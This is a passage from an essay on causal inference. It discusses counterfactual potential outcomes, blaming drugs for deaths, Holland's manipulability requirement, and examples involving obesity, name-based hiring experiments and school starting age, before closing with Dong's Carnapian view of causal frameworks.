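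Some people may also care about harm for its own sake. Mueller and Pearl describe a drug that relieves pain and leaves the death rate at 10%. It may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save a tenth of patients and kill another tenth. They think many people would take the drug in the first situation and avoid it in the second. A patient who can't tell which group she belongs to has a 10% chance of dying in either situation, with or without the drug, so she gains nothing by refusing it. Her doctor may still feel differently about causing a death than about failing to prevent one, and no trial can determine how much weight he should give that feeling.

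### When there is a fact about the other outcome

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) tries to settle the dispute by asking what the potential outcomes represent. Pearl assumes that if a model gives only probabilities, one can add variables that determine the outcome. Beckers accepts Pearl's account of counterfactuals when those variables stand for something real, such as a gene that controls how a patient responds. But he argues that such variables don't always exist, even if the world is fundamentally deterministic.

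Suppose that the most detailed description of a system allows three states, each with its own outcome, and a model records only whether the system is in state 1. When it isn't, either of two outcomes may follow. Adding a variable that distinguishes state 2 from state 3 would remove the uncertainty. But Pearl's models require every combination of values to be possible, so the new variable would also need two possible values when the system is in state 1. State 1 can't be subdivided, so the difference between those values would represent nothing in the world.

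Beckers proposes treating the two potential outcomes as independent when a model includes every real cause and still doesn't determine the outcome. Dawid briefly suggested the same in 2000. If 60% of patients recover with the drug and 40% without it, independence implies that the drug helps 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of patients and harms 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so each share has a single value instead of a range.

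Beckers illustrates independence with a Russian roulette example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil. One gun has six chambers, the other has seven, and each holds a single bullet. The player picks a gun, spins and fires. If the spins are independent, someone who switches from the six-chamber gun to the seven-chamber gun has a 1/6 × 6/7 chance (about 14%) of being saved by the switch and a 5/6 × 1/7 chance (about 12%) of being killed by it. Under a rule that requires the benefit to be three times the harm, people would have to keep the more dangerous gun. Such rules seem to me to go wrong here, because if chance alone decides who is harmed, they protect nobody in particular.

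### Blaming a drug for a death

Courts have to ask what caused events that have already happened. In *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2016) accept that some form of counterfactual reasoning "appears unavoidable" for such questions, but warn that the answers usually depend on untestable assumptions.

Suppose a patient took the drug with the 60% recovery rate, did not recover, and sues the maker. If the drug is safe, it is never to blame for a failure to recover. If it is mixed, it is always to blame, because everyone who fails to recover with it would have recovered without it. On Beckers's proposal, the probability that the patient would have recovered without the drug is 40%, whether or not the patient recovered with it. If a court asked whether the drug was more likely than not the cause, its verdict would depend on which of these assumptions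 it made, though all of them fit the drug trial's results perfectly.

A trial can sometimes put a useful lower bound on the probability that a treatment caused a particular death. In CAST, 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo, so the drugs killed at least 4.8% of the patients who took them. If a patient died on one of the drugs, the probability that she would have lived on placebo was therefore at least 4.8 ÷ 8.3, or about 58%. This bound is above one half because the drugs more than doubled the death rate. The true bound could be lower because of sampling error.

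In the lawsuit over the other drug, the pragmatic defence fails at its third premise, that trials can show how well a method serves its aim. Two methods can predict the same results for every trial and still assign the blame differently. A theory of causation wouldn't obviously help the court either. Lewis and Armstrong could agree that the drug was to blame if the patient would otherwise have recovered, but they would still need to know whether she would have. That depends on her body and how far it determined the outcome. Beckers's proposal applies only if the model includes every cause, which he expects mainly of systems that people have built, such as computer programs.

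### No causation without manipulation

Potential outcomes also raise a question about what can be a cause. The effect of a treatment on a patient is the difference between her outcomes under two treatments, so it must make sense to suppose that she could have had either. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland concluded from this that only something that can be manipulated can be a cause. According to Greiner's *Causation and Manipulation*, he and Rubin had made up the motto "no causation without manipulation". Holland allowed that physical or ethical obstacles might prevent the manipulation, as long as it was possible in principle.

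According to the excerpts in *Causes*, Holland held that causes are "only those things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments". In 2003 he added that causes are experiences people undergo, not attributes they possess. On this view a drug can be a cause, but a person's race or a pupil's performance at school cannot. A teacher can assign a pupil extra help with homework, which may raise her marks, but the treatment is then the help rather than her performance.

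Pearl rejects the restriction. He insists in *Causation and decision* that "The moon causes tides" is a legitimate causal statement, and that we can understand it without imagining moving the moon. He can write do(X = x) for a variable that nobody can change and calculate as usual. Woodward's account is closer to Pearl's on this point, since a passing star's effect on the moon could count as an intervention.

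### Obesity

The moon is a fairly easy case because it is clear what moving it would involve. Obesity is harder because people can lose weight in many ways. Suppose that of 1,000 people with obesity, 100 will die within ten years. If they all reached the same lower weight, 80 would die if they did it by eating less, 70 if by exercising, and 130 if by taking up smoking. The expression P(death | do(weight = lower)) then seems to have three values.

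Records of people's weights don't show these differences. If half of the thinner people had lost weight by exercising and half by smoking, 100 in 1,000 of them would die, the same rate as among people with obesity. An analyst might conclude that weight has no effect on survival, even though each way of losing weight changes the death rate.

The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that a variable's effects may be ill-defined if researchers can't conceive of it as a treatment in a randomised experiment. They would have researchers ask about diets or exercise programmes rather than obesity. Dong reports in *The Ontology of Causation* that Pearl replied in 2018 by distinguishing claims that guide policy from claims that express knowledge. "Obesity causes deaths" is vaguer than a claim about a diet and gives a minister less guidance, but scientists also want to understand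 what happens in the body.

Woodward's conditions for an intervention remove some of the ambiguity. Smoking damages the lungs whatever it does to weight, so taking it up isn't an intervention on weight. Neither is exercise if it strengthens the heart directly. If eating less affects survival only through weight, the weight loss itself prevents 20 deaths. That number is useful because it implies that exercise prevents 20 deaths through weight loss and another 10 directly, so people who exercise without losing weight should still benefit. A trial could check this.

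But there may be no such clean way to change weight. Two diets might remove fat from different parts of the body and so affect the heart differently. Researchers would then have to split weight into more specific variables, as with total cholesterol. Hernán and Taubman's warning is right in that situation, but it gives no reason to stop treating body fat as a cause once researchers have specified which fat they mean.

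### Race and sex on a job application

Experimenters can't assign people a race or a sex, but they can assign the name on a job application. Economists have sent employers large numbers of invented applications that were alike except for the applicant's name. In one version, some names are common among white Americans and others among Black Americans. Suppose 500 employers receive an application with a white-sounding name and 60 of them call back, while only 40 of another 500 call back about the same application with a Black-sounding name. Because the names are assigned at random, the difference is an effect of the name.

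Holland's rule allows this conclusion, since the name is a treatment. Woodward would similarly interpret a claim about sex discrimination as a claim about what would happen if something changed the employer's belief about the applicant's sex. The experiment only approximates an intervention on that belief, because a name may also suggest how wealthy the applicant's parents are, and an employer might be responding to that.

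The name experiment measures only part of what people might mean by the effect of race. What a Black applicant's chances would have been if she had been white depends on what else would have been different. If her application would have been the same, the experiment gives a fair estimate. If the change goes back to her birth, her neighbourhood, her schools and her parents' wealth might have been different too, and so might her application. The Berkeley admissions figures raised the same choice, between the effect of sex on a committee's decisions and its total effect on admission.

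Each question bears on a different action. The experiment suggests that if employers removed names from applications, identical applications would get the same response. But that change would not help an applicant whose school had taught her less. A government needs to study schools to predict the effect of improving them. So people can investigate most practical questions about race and sex by changing something else. This supports Holland's advice about research more than his claim about causes. The invented employers called fewer applicants because of the applicants' perceived race, and it would be odd to say that race had nothing to do with it.

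### The age at which children start school

Even an experimenter with unlimited powers could not answer some causal questions. Woodward discusses one example, whether starting school later affects a child's test scores. A child's age at the test equals her age on starting school plus her time in school. A child who started at six and one who started at seven will differ in schooling if they take the test at the same age, and in age if they take it after the same time in school. Because of this equation, nobody can change the starting age while holding the other two fixed.

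Suppose that scores follow this equation:

Score = 10 × age + 20 × years in school

Starting age has no effect of its own here. But the following equation gives every child the same score:

Score = 15 × age + 15 × years in school − 5 × starting age

Here a later start appears to do direct harm. Under either equation, a child who takes the test at eight scores 120 after starting at six and 100 after starting at seven. Since starting age is age minus years in school, the equations predict the same score for every possible child. On an interventionist account, the question of which equation is right has no answer, because no possible intervention corresponds to it. Beckers's requirement that variables be able to take any combination of values would also rule out a model containing all three variables.

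The school question differs from the lawsuit over the drug, where it makes sense to suppose that the patient had not taken the drug, and the difficulty is finding out what would have followed. A government also doesn't need to answer the school question. If children start at seven instead of six, their scores at age eight fall from 120 to 100, while their scores after two years of school rise from 120 to 130. An experiment could establish both effects. The government has to decide which matters more to it, and knowing a separate effect of starting age would give it no further information.

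### Dong's Carnapian approach

Holland and Pearl disagree about what can be a cause. Their disagreement sounds metaphysical, and it affects what researchers do. An epidemiologist who follows Holland will run trials of diets but decline to estimate how many deaths obesity causes, while one who follows Pearl may draw an arrow from obesity to death and make the estimate. If the disagreement is metaphysical, Woodward may be wrong that people can work out good methods without first settling what causation is.

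Dong uses this dispute to defend an approach based on the work of Rudolf Carnap, a twentieth-century philosopher who was suspicious of metaphysics. Carnap distinguished questions within a framework, a system of terms and rules, from questions about the framework as a whole. Within the framework of whole numbers, "Is there a prime number between 7 and 13?" has a definite answer, 11. "Are there really numbers?" is a question about the framework. Carnap thought it made sense only as a practical question about whether to adopt this way of talking, which people should answer by considering how useful the framework is.

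Dong treats "What can be a cause?" in the same way. Holland's framework takes the randomised experiment as its model, and its main goal is to inform policy, so it can reasonably count only treatments as causes. Pearl wants to represent the structure that produces the data, so he needs arrows from attributes such as obesity. Dong doesn't think this makes causal claims arbitrary, because once researchers have chosen their variables, whether one affects another is a matter of fact.

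He also argues that the usual metaphysical theories would not have helped. Lewis might have said that only perfectly natural properties can be causes, but an epidemiologist studying obesity could not use that advice. A believer in powers would have to say whether obesity has a power to kill, and the general theory of powers does not settle that.

The dispute therefore supports Woodward more than it first appears. He never denied that methodology needs an ontology in the sense of a choice of variables and kinds. Dong says his own notion of ontology includes that sense but also covers rules about what may count as a cause. He adds that ontology and method adjust to each other as research goes on, with neither coming first. In obesity research, for example, trials might show that different diets have different effects, researchers might then divide obesity into several variables, and the new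 variables might suggest new trials. Researchers could do all of this without choosing between Lewis's and Armstrong's accounts of causation.

Some work suggests that the frameworks of Holland and Pearl are mathematically equivalent or at least compatible. Dong expects this would soften their disagreement about causes, but he leaves open how.

The pragmatic defence does not need a view as strong as Carnap's. Dong follows Carnap in holding that the question of whether causation exists independently of every framework has no true answer, but admits that he has no conclusive argument against metaphysicians who think it does.

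The approach is also less convincing for individual counterfactuals. Researchers can choose whether to talk about obesity or diets, and then test their claims. But if a court chose between Pearl's and Beckers's treatment of a patient's potential outcomes for convenience, it would be choosing whether the drug company pays. The company could fairly object that whether its drug harmed this patient does not depend on which framework suits the court.
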